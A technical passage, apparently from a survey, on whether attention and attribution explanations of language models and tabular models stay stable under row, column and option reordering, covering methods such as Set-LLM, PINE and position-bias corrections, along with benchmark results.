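Bob gives Carla 0.3 of his attention in both matrices, although the entry has moved from the second row and third column to the third row and first column.

If the question stays at the end while the other tokens move, each token keeps the attention weight it receives from the question, so the attention is equivariant. The question's vector doesn't change, so the answer computed from it is invariant. The cell scores have an equivariance score of 1 and an AUROC spread of zero.

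### Where the mask and the positional encoding break the proof

A causal mask breaks the proof because it stays fixed when the tokens move. The mask is a matrix $M$ with a 1 wherever one token may attend to another. The proof requires the mask to become $PMP^T$, so that each token can still attend to the same tokens. But the model applies the same $M$ to every input, so moving a token changes which other tokens it can attend to.

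Positional encoding breaks the first step of the proof. If the model adds a matrix $E$ of position signals to the token vectors, the proof requires the reordered input to be $P(X+E)$, where each signal moves with its token, but the actual input is $PX+E$, where the signals stay in place. With rotary encoding, reordering changes the match scores because they depend on the distance between two tokens.

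Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, identify the causal mask and positional encodings as the only two parts of a standard transformer that depend on order. Removing only one doesn't guarantee permutation invariance. Egressy and Stühmer cite a proof that a model can reconstruct the order of its input from the causal mask alone. LLaDA and ModernBERT have no causal mask but still have positional encodings, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

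Removing both parts would reduce the table to a bag of words, in which nothing connects 95000 to Bob rather than to Carla. We want invariance to moving whole rows while keeping the order of the tokens inside each row.

### Four possible results of a shuffle

The proof tells us what to expect from a model that is invariant by design. With any other model, we have to interpret what we observe. After a shuffle, the model's output either changes or stays the same, and so does each item's score:

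| | Scores stay with their items | Scores change |
|---|---|---|
| **Output stays the same** | What an invariant model would produce, though other models can produce it too | The method is at fault if the model is invariant; otherwise the result doesn't tell us |
| **Output changes** | The scores miss whatever changed | The scores may be reporting a real change in the model |

An unchanged output with changed scores is the hardest combination to interpret. Suppose a merged payroll file lists Bob twice, under Engineering and under Platform, with a salary of 95000 in both rows. Two models both answer 95000 in every row order.

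The first model is invariant. It outputs 95000 as long as at least one of Bob's rows is present. To explain its answer, we delete rows from the top down, without restoring them, and credit the row whose deletion changes the answer. Deleting Bob's upper row doesn't change the answer, so his lower row always gets the credit. If the two rows swap places, the credit moves from one to the other. The model treats both rows alike, so this instability comes from the explanation method.

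The second model always copies the salary from the first of Bob's rows, so its attention is on the Engineering row or the Platform row, depending on which comes first. Here the explanation should change, because the model used a different row. An observer who has only the answers and the scores can't tell these two situations apart.

For a model that is invariant on every possible input, we can prove that changing scores are wrong. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output, such as the probability of 95000, and measure the importance of item $i$ by deleting it:

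$$\phi_i(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

Reordering the table changes neither term, so each item has the same true importance in every order. If scores meant to measure that importance change after a shuffle, they must be wrong in at least one order.

The argument holds only if the model is invariant on the shortened tables as well as the full one. Suppose a model gives 95000 a probability of 0.9 in two row orders. Without Carla's row, the probability is still 0.9 in the first order but drops to 0.6 in the second. Carla's row then has an importance of 0 in the first order and 0.3 in the second, and both values are correct, even though the output for the full table is the same in both orders.

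When the output changes but the scores don't, the scores are at best incomplete. The equal-attention model in the previous section is an example, because its attention weights stay the same while each row's influence changes with its position.

If the attention and the answer both change when the irrelevant inputs are shuffled, the explanation may be faithful. But the shuffle alters every later step of the computation, so the two could also change for separate reasons.

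### An unchanged answer does not prove invariance

Comparing only the final answers hides changes in their probabilities. The probability of the answer 95000 could fall from 0.98 to 0.45 after a shuffle and still be the highest. Wang and colleagues tested language models as judges of pairs of responses to the same prompt. When they swapped the two responses, Llama-3-70B-Instruct changed its verdict on about 10% of pairs and the 8-billion-parameter version on about 18%. Both models have a causal mask and rotary encoding, so the swap also changed their computation on the pairs where the verdict stayed the same.

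Testing a few shuffles can also miss the orders that change a model's output. Egressy and Stühmer trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four answer options. Its accuracy averaged 55.2% across all possible orders of the options, but it answered only 23.7% of the questions correctly under all of them.

Suppose the answer to a question changes in just one of the 24 possible orders. If we test the original order and four different shuffles, as in the stress test, we have an 83% chance of missing it.

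### Set-LLM: removing order between designated items

Set-LLM is a way of modifying an existing left-to-right model so that it ignores the order of certain items. The user marks which parts of the prompt form a set, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. The rest remains ordinary text. Egressy and Stühmer make four changes:

1. They remove the ordinary positional encoding.
2. They replace the causal mask with a prefix mask, which lets all tokens in the prompt attend to each other. The answer is still generated from left to right.
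3. They number the tokens again, but start every item in a set from the same position.
4. They stop tokens in one item from attending to tokens in another item of the same set.

The payroll shows how this works, although Egressy and Stühmer did not test tables. If the header takes up positions 0 to 4 and each row has five tokens, every row gets positions 5 to 9. "Bob" and "Carla" are both at position 5, and their salaries are both at position 9. The question starts at position 20, as it would in ordinary numbering.

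The fourth change is necessary because the new numbering creates an ambiguity. Both salaries are at position 9, so swapping 95000 and 83000 between Bob and Carla would leave the same tokens at the same positions. With every token attending to every other, the model would compute the same answer for both tables. The new mask prevents this:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if tokens } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in different items of the same set} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

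The token 95000 can now attend to "Bob" but not directly to "Carla", so its vector differs between the two tables. Rows can still exchange information indirectly, since each row can attend to the question and the question can attend to every row.

The proof from the start of this section now applies to whole items. When a row moves, its tokens keep their position numbers, and the same pairs of tokens can attend to each other. The mask therefore becomes $PMP^T$, and the attention matrix becomes $PAP^T$. Cell scores from such a model would have zero AUROC spread over row shuffles.

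Egressy and Stühmer also tested intermediate versions of Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge, training each version separately:

| Attention within the prompt | Position numbers | Average accuracy over orders | Correct in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Ordinary | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Causal | None | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| All tokens | Ordinary | 57.6% | 27.5% |
| All tokens | None | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| All tokens | Same start for each item | 51.3% | 51.3% |
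| No attention between items | Same start for each item | 57.8% | 57.8% |

These results match the proof. Removing only the positional encoding or only the causal mask leaves a large gap between the two accuracy columns, and removing both closes it. The bag-of-words model in the fourth row is perfectly invariant, but its accuracy is only 7 percentage points above random guessing.

Further training on about 10,000 general instructions raised Set-LLM's accuracy to 65.0%. With the same extra training, the ordinary model averaged 56.3% across orders and answered only 26.9% of questions correctly in every order. Across five base models and four benchmarks, Set-LLM had higher average accuracy than the ordinary model in 18 of 20 comparisons.

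A simpler way to get an invariant answer is to run an ordinary model on every order and take a majority vote. Set-LLM beat majority voting in 16 of 20 comparisons and was much faster. Evaluating Gemma 2B on ARC took 365 seconds with Set-LLM, 358 with the ordinary model and 8,621 with majority voting. Voting also produces many different attention patterns, and the majority answer doesn't determine which one to use as the explanation.

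The main drawback of Set-LLM is that it needs fine-tuning, because the original model was not trained on inputs of this kind. Fine-tuning took one to four hours per benchmark on a single high-end GPU. Evaluation also required 32-bit numbers, because at lower precision, adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results, and these differences build up from layer to layer. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions and models with up to 8 billion parameters, so performance on long tables is unknown.

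### PINE: arranging documents by attention

PINE, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs no training. It keeps the model's weights and changes how attention works when the model runs. The items can be documents, candidate responses or the conditions of a maths problem. In each layer and head, PINE does the following:

1. It lets documents attend to each other in both directions, but keeps attention causal within each document.
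2. It calculates an importance score for every document from attention weights computed without positional encoding.
3. It assigns positions according to these scores, with the most important document closest to the token or document that is attending.
4. It computes the actual attention using the new positions.

The importance of document $D_2$ to document $D_1$ is

$$\text{Importance}(D_1, D_2) = \frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{i \in D_1}\sum_{j \in D_2} \text{softmax}\left(q_i k_j^T/\sqrt{d}\right)$$

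where $|D_2|$ is the number of tokens in $D_2$. Without this division, Wang and colleagues found that the models replaced their position bias with a bias towards long documents. The summed cell scores in the stress test favour long cells for the same reason.

Suppose each payroll row is a document and a token in the answer gives them importance scores of 0.01 for Alice, 0.04 for Bob and 0.02 for Carla. PINE places Alice's row furthest from that token, then Carla's, then Bob's. The scores don't depend on the order in which the user supplied the rows, so the arrangement doesn't either. A different token may produce a different arrangement, and a document always takes the last position when one of its own tokens is attending.

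The resulting vectors are the same for every input order in the first layer, and therefore in all later layers. The proof assumes that no two documents have exactly equal scores. Near-ties could still be a problem in practice, because a tiny rounding difference might swap the two documents' positions.

PINE's attention is therefore stable, but it can amplify errors in the initial scores. If those scores wrongly favour Carla's row, PINE moves that row closer whatever the input order. Rotary encoding tends to favour nearby tokens, so the row may get even more attention. The final heat map would then show consistent attention to Carla's row, partly because PINE moved the row closer.

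Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.4% overall and from 78.9% to 87.6% on reasoning problems. Most of the other models also improved, but Qwen1.5-72B-Chat's overall accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.8%.

On questions answered from retrieved documents, PINE scored 1.2 points higher than the average for ordinary inference when there were 10 documents and 2.0 points lower when there were 20. Wang and colleagues suspect that the importance scores become less accurate when there are many documents. Their code, which they had not optimised, took about twice as long as ordinary inference with two responses and eight times as long with 20 documents.

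They also tested an older method that, like Set-LLM, blocks attention between documents and gives them all the same positions, but doesn't retrain the model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method's accuracy on the reasoning problems was 56.5%, compared with 65.3% for ordinary inference and 73.4% for PINE. So Set-LLM's good results with a similar mask probably depend on its training.

### Models built for tables

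Some models never turn the table into a string of text. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines three of them, Mitra, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2. Each receives a table of labelled rows and predicts the label of a new row. For example, it could predict a new employee's department from the other columns.

TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra are all designed to ignore the order of the labelled rows. In tests on 49 datasets, shuffling the rows never changed the label that TabPFNv2 or TabICLv2 predicted. Mitra's predictions changed slightly. Over 20 shuffles of each of 48 datasets, its probabilities moved by less than 0.3% on average, the largest change per dataset averaged 1 to 3%, and at least 99.5% of predicted labels stayed the same.

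Biloš and colleagues attribute Mitra's differences to rounding. Changes of 1 to 3% seem large for rounding, since their run used 32-bit numbers and Egressy and Stühmer found no differences at that precision. Another order-dependent step may contribute. Whatever the cause, the software still needs testing even if the model is invariant in theory.

Mitra's predictions don't depend on column order, by design, but those of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 do. Reordering the columns changed TabPFNv2's accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on one dataset. Biloš and colleagues removed the position signals responsible with almost no loss of accuracy, but the edited models are invariant only to certain reorderings, such as cyclic shifts.

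Too much invariance can also remove information that an explanation needs. In one theoretical example, each row has three yes-or-no columns and the label equals the first column. A model that ignores the order of the values within each row can't distinguish yes-no-no from no-yes-no or no-no-yes. It can label at most six of the eight possible rows correctly. If its attention also depends only on the values, the first two cells of yes-yes-no must get equal scores, although only the first determines the label.

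Attention can also be equally stable in two models but informative in only one, as with TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2. Biloš and colleagues tested whether a vote weighted by attention could predict each model's output. If a new employee's row gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to rows labelled Sales, Engineering and Sales, the vote is 0.7 for Sales and 0.3 for Engineering.

| | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
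| Accuracy of the model | 0.854 | 0.864 |
| Accuracy of the attention vote | 0.804 | 0.470 |
| Accuracy of the nearest class average | 0.523 | 0.854 |

In TabPFNv2, the vote at one late layer had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's probabilities. Replacing that layer's attention with equal weights reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49. This is good evidence that the attention weights there help explain the predictions.

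The same vote fails for TabICLv2, where it does no better than always guessing the most common label. A much better rule is to average the final vectors of all the rows with each label and choose the label whose average is closest to the new row. Attention still matters in TabICLv2, since making it uniform in all twelve main layers reduced accuracy by 29 points. But treating its largest attention weights as votes would give a stable and misleading account of its predictions.

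### Shuffle tests of table embeddings

Researchers have also run shuffle tests on embeddings, which are vectors that represent a row, a column or a whole table. *TEmBed-T* (2026), a benchmark for table embeddings, describes two earlier studies, one of them *Observatory*, that measured how much embeddings change when rows and columns are shuffled. Both found that some models are more sensitive to order than others.

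Pang, Jian and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRL-BENCH* that *Observatory* measures properties of embeddings, such as insensitivity to order, rather than how well the embeddings work on a task. They measured task performance across 20 models and 16 tasks. No model was best at everything, and general text models often did best on tasks where the table's wording gave strong clues.

Shuffle tests of embeddings also have a weakness, which *TEmBed-T* identifies. A shuffled table contains the same tokens as the original, so a bag-of-words model passes even though it ignores which values belong together. A better test also includes a table with the same tokens but different facts. For the payroll, we could embed one version with the rows reordered and another with Bob's and Carla's salaries swapped. The embedding should stay close to the original's in the first case and move away from it in the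 second.

*Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026) ran this test with nine combinations of row and column changes. Only HyTrel and TARTE stayed close to perfect in all nine. The other approaches' accuracy fell to chance or below when the reordering was strong, because they treated a heavily reordered table as less similar to the original than one with scrambled facts.

The same control would be useful for attention-based explanations. After a row shuffle, each cell should keep its score. After a swap of the two salaries, the high score should move from 95000 to 83000, which is now Bob's salary. A model that gives every token the same weight passes the first check but fails the second.

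### Stable attention to the wrong cells

Suppose an invariant model ignores the name in the question and always returns the highest salary in the table. When asked what Bob earns, it correctly answers 95000 in all six row orders, and its attention is always on that cell. The answer and the explanation are both stable, but the model also gives 95000, wrongly, when asked what Alice earns. Changing the question reveals this error, which no amount of row shuffling would.

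If a model is invariant by design, we know the result of a shuffle test before running it. The test can reveal rounding differences or a software error, but it can't provide evidence that the model uses the right cells. A small spread is more informative for an ordinary language model, because position could have affected the scores.

On ARC-Challenge, Set-LLM's best version of Gemma 2B answered 65.0% of the questions correctly in every order and the other 35.0% incorrectly in every order. The proof implies that its attention was as stable on the questions it got wrong as on those it got right.

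## Do other explanation methods depend on position, and can the dependence be removed?

Explanations based on gradients or on deleting parts of the input also depend on position. Researchers have tried averaging an explanation over many orderings, which makes it stable but hides the model's sensitivity to order without reducing it. They have also tried estimating how attention varies with position and subtracting that pattern, which helped with some models and made no difference with another.

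### How gradients and deletions assign importance

A gradient-based method calculates how much the output would change if one input token's vector changed slightly. Vanilla Gradient, the simplest version, uses the size of this effect as the token's score. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the token's vector. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of inputs from a blank baseline to the real text, so that the scores add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the real text.

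A deletion-based method removes parts of the input and records how the output changes. LIME deletes many random sets of tokens and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP averages a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens. Deletion can introduce its own position effect. If we cut Alice's row from the payroll, the rows below it move up, so the output may change because her data is gone or because the other rows have moved. Replacing her row with filler of the same length keeps the other rows in place.

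Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that if a model is exactly invariant to reordering, both kinds of score are equivariant, meaning that each item keeps its score when the order changes, provided that reordering leaves the baseline or filler unchanged. Methods with a random baseline don't meet this condition, and their scores were not fully equivariant in the experiments.

The guarantee can also fail when a model is only nearly invariant. In one test, an image classifier's predictions stayed almost the same under rotations and reflections throughout training, but its gradients lost their equivariance. So a language model that gives the same answer in nearly every row order could have gradient scores that change a lot when the rows are reordered.

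### Position bias when there is nothing to learn

*Explanation Bias is a Product* tested six explanation methods on a task with no solution, in which each input was a random sequence of 20 tokens with a random label. The researchers trained BERT and ModernBERT ten times each, with different random seeds, on three datasets of this kind. The models performed at about chance level. For each of 1,000 test inputs, the researchers recorded the position of the highest-scoring token. Without position bias, each position would have the highest-scoring token equally often.

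The study compares distributions of these positions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

It uses this distance in three measures:

- Bias-agg is the distance between a method's positions, pooled over all ten training runs, and an even spread.
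- Bias-cons is the average distance between pairs of training runs, so a high value means that the preferred positions depend on the random seed.
- Bias-attr is the average distance between one method and the other five on the same type of model.

Here is Bias-agg for position:

| Method | Words and full stops: BERT | ModernBERT | Full stops and commas: BERT | ModernBERT | 20 different marks: BERT | ModernBERT |
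|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients × Input | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

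Vanilla Gradient strongly favoured the start of the input with ModernBERT on full stops and commas, where its distance was 0.66. We would get the same distance if about three quarters of the top tokens came from one position and the rest were spread evenly. Integrated Gradients had a distance of only 0.16 for the same models and data. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of the 18 comparisons, but usually more bias towards particular tokens.

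The method with the highest Bias-attr also had the highest Bias-agg for position in all six combinations of model and dataset. The study cautiously suggests that a method that disagrees with the others is more likely to be wrong. But the measures agree partly because of arithmetic. If five methods are fairly close to an even spread and one is far from it, that one must also be far from the other five.

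The outlier may even be accurate, because the outputs of a model trained on random labels could really be most sensitive to the first token. Vanilla Gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, while Integrated Gradients measures contribution relative to a blank input, so the two can differ without either being wrong. Bias-cons for position averaged 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, so part of the preference varied with the training run.

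### Three sentences in six orders

A second experiment in the same study is closer to a row shuffle. Each input joined three sentences, and the model had to tell whether all of them described a cause or none did. Every triple appeared in all six orders, with 900 triples for training and 100 for testing. Both models learned the task almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) above 0.98.

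If an explanation depended only on content, its top token would be in the same sentence in all six orders, and so would fall twice in each of the three positions. BERT's top tokens fell more often in the last sentence, especially for inputs without a cause. For ModernBERT, Bias-agg was 0.01 to 0.03 on inputs without a cause, and ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for SHAP on inputs with one. By our calculation, 0.11 corresponds to about 46% of top tokens in one position and 27% in each of the others.

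These low values don't show that the explanations were equivariant. A method that picked one of the three sentences at random each time would also produce an even spread, although its choice would usually change after a shuffle. We could settle this with the study's data by counting how often each method chose the same sentence across the six orders of a triple.

### Position in each layer of left-to-right models

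*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* measured position effects in GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. It used layer conductance, which extends Integrated Gradients to the model's internal vectors and estimates how much each position in each layer contributes to the prediction.

The researchers moved a window of ten words through a text, one word at a time, and had the model predict the next word. Every word they analysed appeared once at each of the ten positions, so differences between positions couldn't come from differences in vocabulary. They then averaged the scores at each position.

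The profiles were almost the same for eight texts and a randomly scrambled story, with correlations above 0.99. The last two positions had about 30 to 40% of the total importance in early layers, compared with the 20% they would have if all positions were equally important. In the final layer, nearly all the importance was at the last position. The preference for the first words was weaker and faded with depth. Windows of 50 words gave similar results in the models tested.

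The result for the final layer is unavoidable because a left-to-right model predicts the next word only from the vector at the last position. In earlier layers, attention may already have copied information from the first word to the last position, and conductance would attribute that information to the last position. The rise with depth therefore shows where the information is in each layer, not which original word it came from.

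The high correlations also apply only to averages over hundreds of words. They show that these models have a stable position pattern, but a single word's score in one window may still depend mostly on the word itself.

### A password in a long prompt

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how explanation methods score irrelevant tokens in long prompts. They hid a sentence containing a password in unrelated text, asked the model for the password and checked that it answered correctly. They then calculated the share of the total score that went to the system prompt, the password sentence and the question, which they treated as the only relevant parts.

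The results for Mistral-7B are below. We calculated the last two columns by dividing the average score of relevant tokens by the average score of irrelevant ones.

| Method | Relevant share, 1,000 tokens | Relevant share, 10,000 tokens | Ratio, 1,000 tokens | Ratio, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
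| Gradient × Input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |

TDD tracks how tokens change the model's predicted word distribution, AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time, and AT2 learns how much weight to give each attention head.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all six methods become unreliable in long prompts, because more than 90% of the score goes to irrelevant text. The shares support this, but much of the fall in the relevant text's share is dilution. Ten times as much text contains about ten times as many irrelevant tokens, and their small scores add up. The average relevant token stood out more in the longer prompt, and the same was true for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For LLaMA-2-7B, however, the two gradient methods got worse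 between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, and Gradient × Input ended below the equal-score baseline.

The published shares are averages over passwords placed between 10% and 90% of the way through the text, so separate results for each depth are needed to tell whether the methods favour particular positions. In an example heat map for AT2, much of the misplaced score went to common function words and punctuation.

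Zhang and colleagues also propose a method, Attention Bias Optimization. It searches for small increases in attention to each token that make the model's answer more likely, and uses these increases as scores. It gave relevant text 45.3% of the score at 1,000 tokens and 15.4% at 10,000. That is much better than the other methods, but most of the score still went to text unrelated to the password.

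### Items that should all count equally

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, used a task in which position should not matter. They gave fifteen models lists of up to 2,000 short items and asked which of two labels was more common. They kept only items that two models had classified correctly on their own, so that hard items wouldn't distort the results.

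In the main test, 55% of the items had the majority label. Each model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst order, and by about 90 points for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Models generally did best when the majority items came first.

For a subset of the models, Chen and colleagues also calculated gradient-based scores, which were generally higher near the beginning and end of the list than in the middle. This pattern may be partly faithful, because the answers did depend on order. The high scores near the end are harder to reconcile with the answers. If late items strongly influenced the answers, models should also do well when the majority comes last, but accuracy in that order was often lower than with random shuffles.

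### Averaging over orderings

Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest making an unstable explanation invariant by averaging it over all allowed reorderings. Cell scores should move with their cells, so we have to return each score to its cell before averaging:

$$\bar{e}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1}\,e(gx)$$

Here $g^{-1}$ undoes the reordering $g$. If we shuffle the table first, the sum contains the same terms in a different order, so each cell has the same average as before and the equivariance score is exactly 1.

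Averaging over every ordering is practical only for tiny tables, because each ordering needs a separate run of the model. With $N$ random orderings, the remaining variation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If a cell's score has a standard deviation of 0.010 across orderings, averaging 25 orderings reduces it to 0.002, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.001. For Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, 100 orderings require 5,000 gradient calculations.

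Rotating the rows, moving the last row to the top each time, takes less compute. In a 20-row table, 20 rotations put every row in every position once. If position only adds a fixed amount to each score, this cancels the position effect exactly. But rotation mostly keeps the same rows next to each other, so it can't remove effects that depend on a row's neighbours.

Scores averaged over row orders may not explain the answer the model gives for any one order. Suppose a model correctly answers 95000 when Bob's row is first or second, and the cell containing 95000 scores 0.050. When his row is last, the model answers 83000 and the correct cell scores only 0.002. The average over all six orders is 0.034. A user whose table has Bob in the last row gets the wrong answer with a heat map that highlights the correct cell.

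Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend averaging only if the model is invariant. With an ordinary language model, averaging removes real differences between runs as well as the explanation method's errors. The AUROC spread would approach zero as we averaged over more orderings, even though the model remained just as sensitive to order.

There is one way to make the average accurate for an ordinary model, which is to average its outputs too. Let $F(x)$ be the average probability of the answer 95000 over all row orders, and let $\phi_i(gx)$ be the drop in that probability when we delete row $i$ from the ordering $gx$. Then

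$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \phi_i(gx) = F(x) - F(x \text{ without } i)$$

This works because when one row is deleted from every ordering, each ordering of the remaining rows appears equally often. The averaged deletion scores therefore exactly equal the deletion scores of a system that runs the model on every ordering and averages the probabilities. That system is invariant to row order, like the modified model of Egressy and Stühmer, but it needs many more runs. The argument doesn't extend to attention weights, because they aren't differences in output.

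Reporting the standard deviation along with the average would show how much the score varies with row order. In the example above, the average is 0.034 and the standard deviation is 0.023, so the score depends heavily on row order. *OrdShap* (2025) calculates two scores for each input feature. One measures the importance of the feature's value regardless of position, and the other measures how moving the feature earlier or later affects the prediction.

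### Subtracting a position curve

Averaging needs many orderings because it makes no assumption about how position affects the scores. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, assume a simple form for the attention that a document receives at position $k$:

$$\text{Attn}(\text{doc},k) = \text{rel}(\text{doc}) + \text{bias}(k) + \epsilon$$

The first term is the document's relevance, the second is the effect of its position, and $\epsilon$ is noise. To estimate the position effect, the method places the same dummy document at each position and measures the attention it receives. It then subtracts this value from the attention the real document receives at that position.

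Suppose the first document gets a score of 0.050 and one in the middle gets 0.030. If a dummy document gets 0.045 in the first position and 0.010 in the middle, subtracting its scores leaves 0.005 and 0.020, so the middle document now ranks higher.

Hsieh and colleagues tested the correction on Vicuna-7B, a left-to-right model, with the document containing the answer in the middle of the list. They counted how often it was among the three highest-scoring documents:

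| | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 30% | 15% |
| Raw attention | 36% | 21% |
| Corrected attention | 74% | 68% |

The raw scores were only slightly better than a random ranking, so the correction recovered a lot of information that the position effect had hidden.

They also checked the assumptions behind the correction. When one document got more attention at position A than at position B, a second document did too in 83% of cases. When one document got more attention than another at position A, it also got more at position B in 72% of cases. Chance would give 50% for both.

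The 72% figure leaves 28% of cases in which the ranking of two documents depended on the position at which the researchers compared them. Subtracting a position curve can't correct these cases, because it removes the same amount from both documents at any given position. Some of these reversals may be noise, but others could come from an interaction between content and position. For example, the model may recognise relevant documents less reliably in the middle of the input.

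Subtracting the curve from a heat map has the same drawback as averaging. If the model used the first document because it came first, the corrected map hides that. But Hsieh and colleagues also changed the attention inside the model while it generated answers. This raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, so in that experiment the correction changed the model's behaviour as well as its explanation.

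### Sorting documents with corrected attention

Attention sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed in 2023, uses attention to order documents. The model starts to answer, and the software records how much attention each document receives. The software then moves the documents with the most attention to the end, where many models use them better, and repeats the process several times.

If attention sorting needs several rounds only because position distorts the attention scores, one round should be enough once the scores are corrected. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*. They assumed that most documents in a prompt are irrelevant, so they excluded the few with the most attention and fitted a curve of attention against position to the rest. They then subtracted the curve from each document's attention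 or divided by it.

They used prompts of about 28,000 tokens in which only one document contained the answer. The two models were both based on Llama 2, and each answered 600 questions:

| Accuracy | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One round, raw attention | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One round, corrected attention | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five rounds, raw attention | 95.5% | 70.7% |

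The correction made no difference to the first model. One round with raw attention had already moved the right document to position 165 of about 166 on average. The YaRN model is much more strongly biased toward late documents, and the correction closed 37% of its gap between one round and five.

Even this partial improvement may be overstated, because Tang and colleagues chose the settings for each model using the same questions on which they report results. Subtraction worked best for one model and division for the other, so a single formula may not suit every model. An automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote most of the paper. The human authors made small revisions and confirmed that the reported results came from code that had been run.

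The remaining gap for the YaRN model suggests that its attention contains errors that a position curve can't remove. If the model barely attends to a relevant document far from the end, subtracting the average for that position can't recover the missing signal. Moving the document closer to the end might help the model recognise it in the next round, although Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

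Their experiment measured answers after sorting, so it does not show whether a position correction would make a heat map of a table more stable. One could test this directly with the row-shuffle data of Kwok and colleagues by estimating a curve for row position from some of the tables, subtracting it from the cell scores in the others, and recalculating the AUROC spread.

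## When attention shifts, does the answer shift too?

Reordering a table can change both a model's attention and its answer, but nobody seems to have published a study that checks, table by table, whether the two change together. The closest evidence comes from one worked example, averages over many questions, and studies that measured only attention or only answers.

### Reordering harms answers about tables

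Dong and colleagues ran the largest test of how reordering affects answers. They used the row and column reorderings and the filtered questions described in the first section to test ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5. Gemini-2.5 also graded every answer from 0 to 1 against the correct one, without access to the table, so the results are grades rather than accuracies. On 500 examples, the grades had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings.

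The search for a harmful order represents the ordering as a matrix of fractional positions, uses gradients to adjust the matrix so that the correct answer becomes less likely, and then rounds it to a real ordering. Gradients aren't available for proprietary models, so the "worst found" column for GPT-4o comes from a simpler search that tries about 30 orders per question.

| Model | Benchmark | Original order | One random order | Worst of 20 random orders | Worst found |
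|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | WTQ | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| | TATQA | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| | FeTaQA | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | WTQ | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| | TATQA | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | FeTaQA | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | WTQ | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | TATQA | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| | FeTaQA | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

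One random order lowers Llama's score on WTQ by 0.15, and the most harmful of twenty lowers it by only 0.02 more. If each shuffle made a different set of questions fail, the score for the worst of twenty would be far lower. The original order may therefore be special, and most other orders about equally bad. Published tables are often sorted and have row labels in the first column, and a full shuffle destroys both features. Reversing the rows keeps neighbouring rows together and lowers Llama's score by only 0.05.

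Reordering columns usually harmed answers more than reordering rows. On TATQA, the worst row order found for Llama lowered its grade by 0.06, and the worst column order lowered it by 0.21. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because shuffling columns changes the order of tokens within every row, which shuffling rows does not do. Kwok and colleagues shuffled only rows in their attention test, so they did not test the type of reordering that seems to harm answers most.

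### Attention in one reordered table

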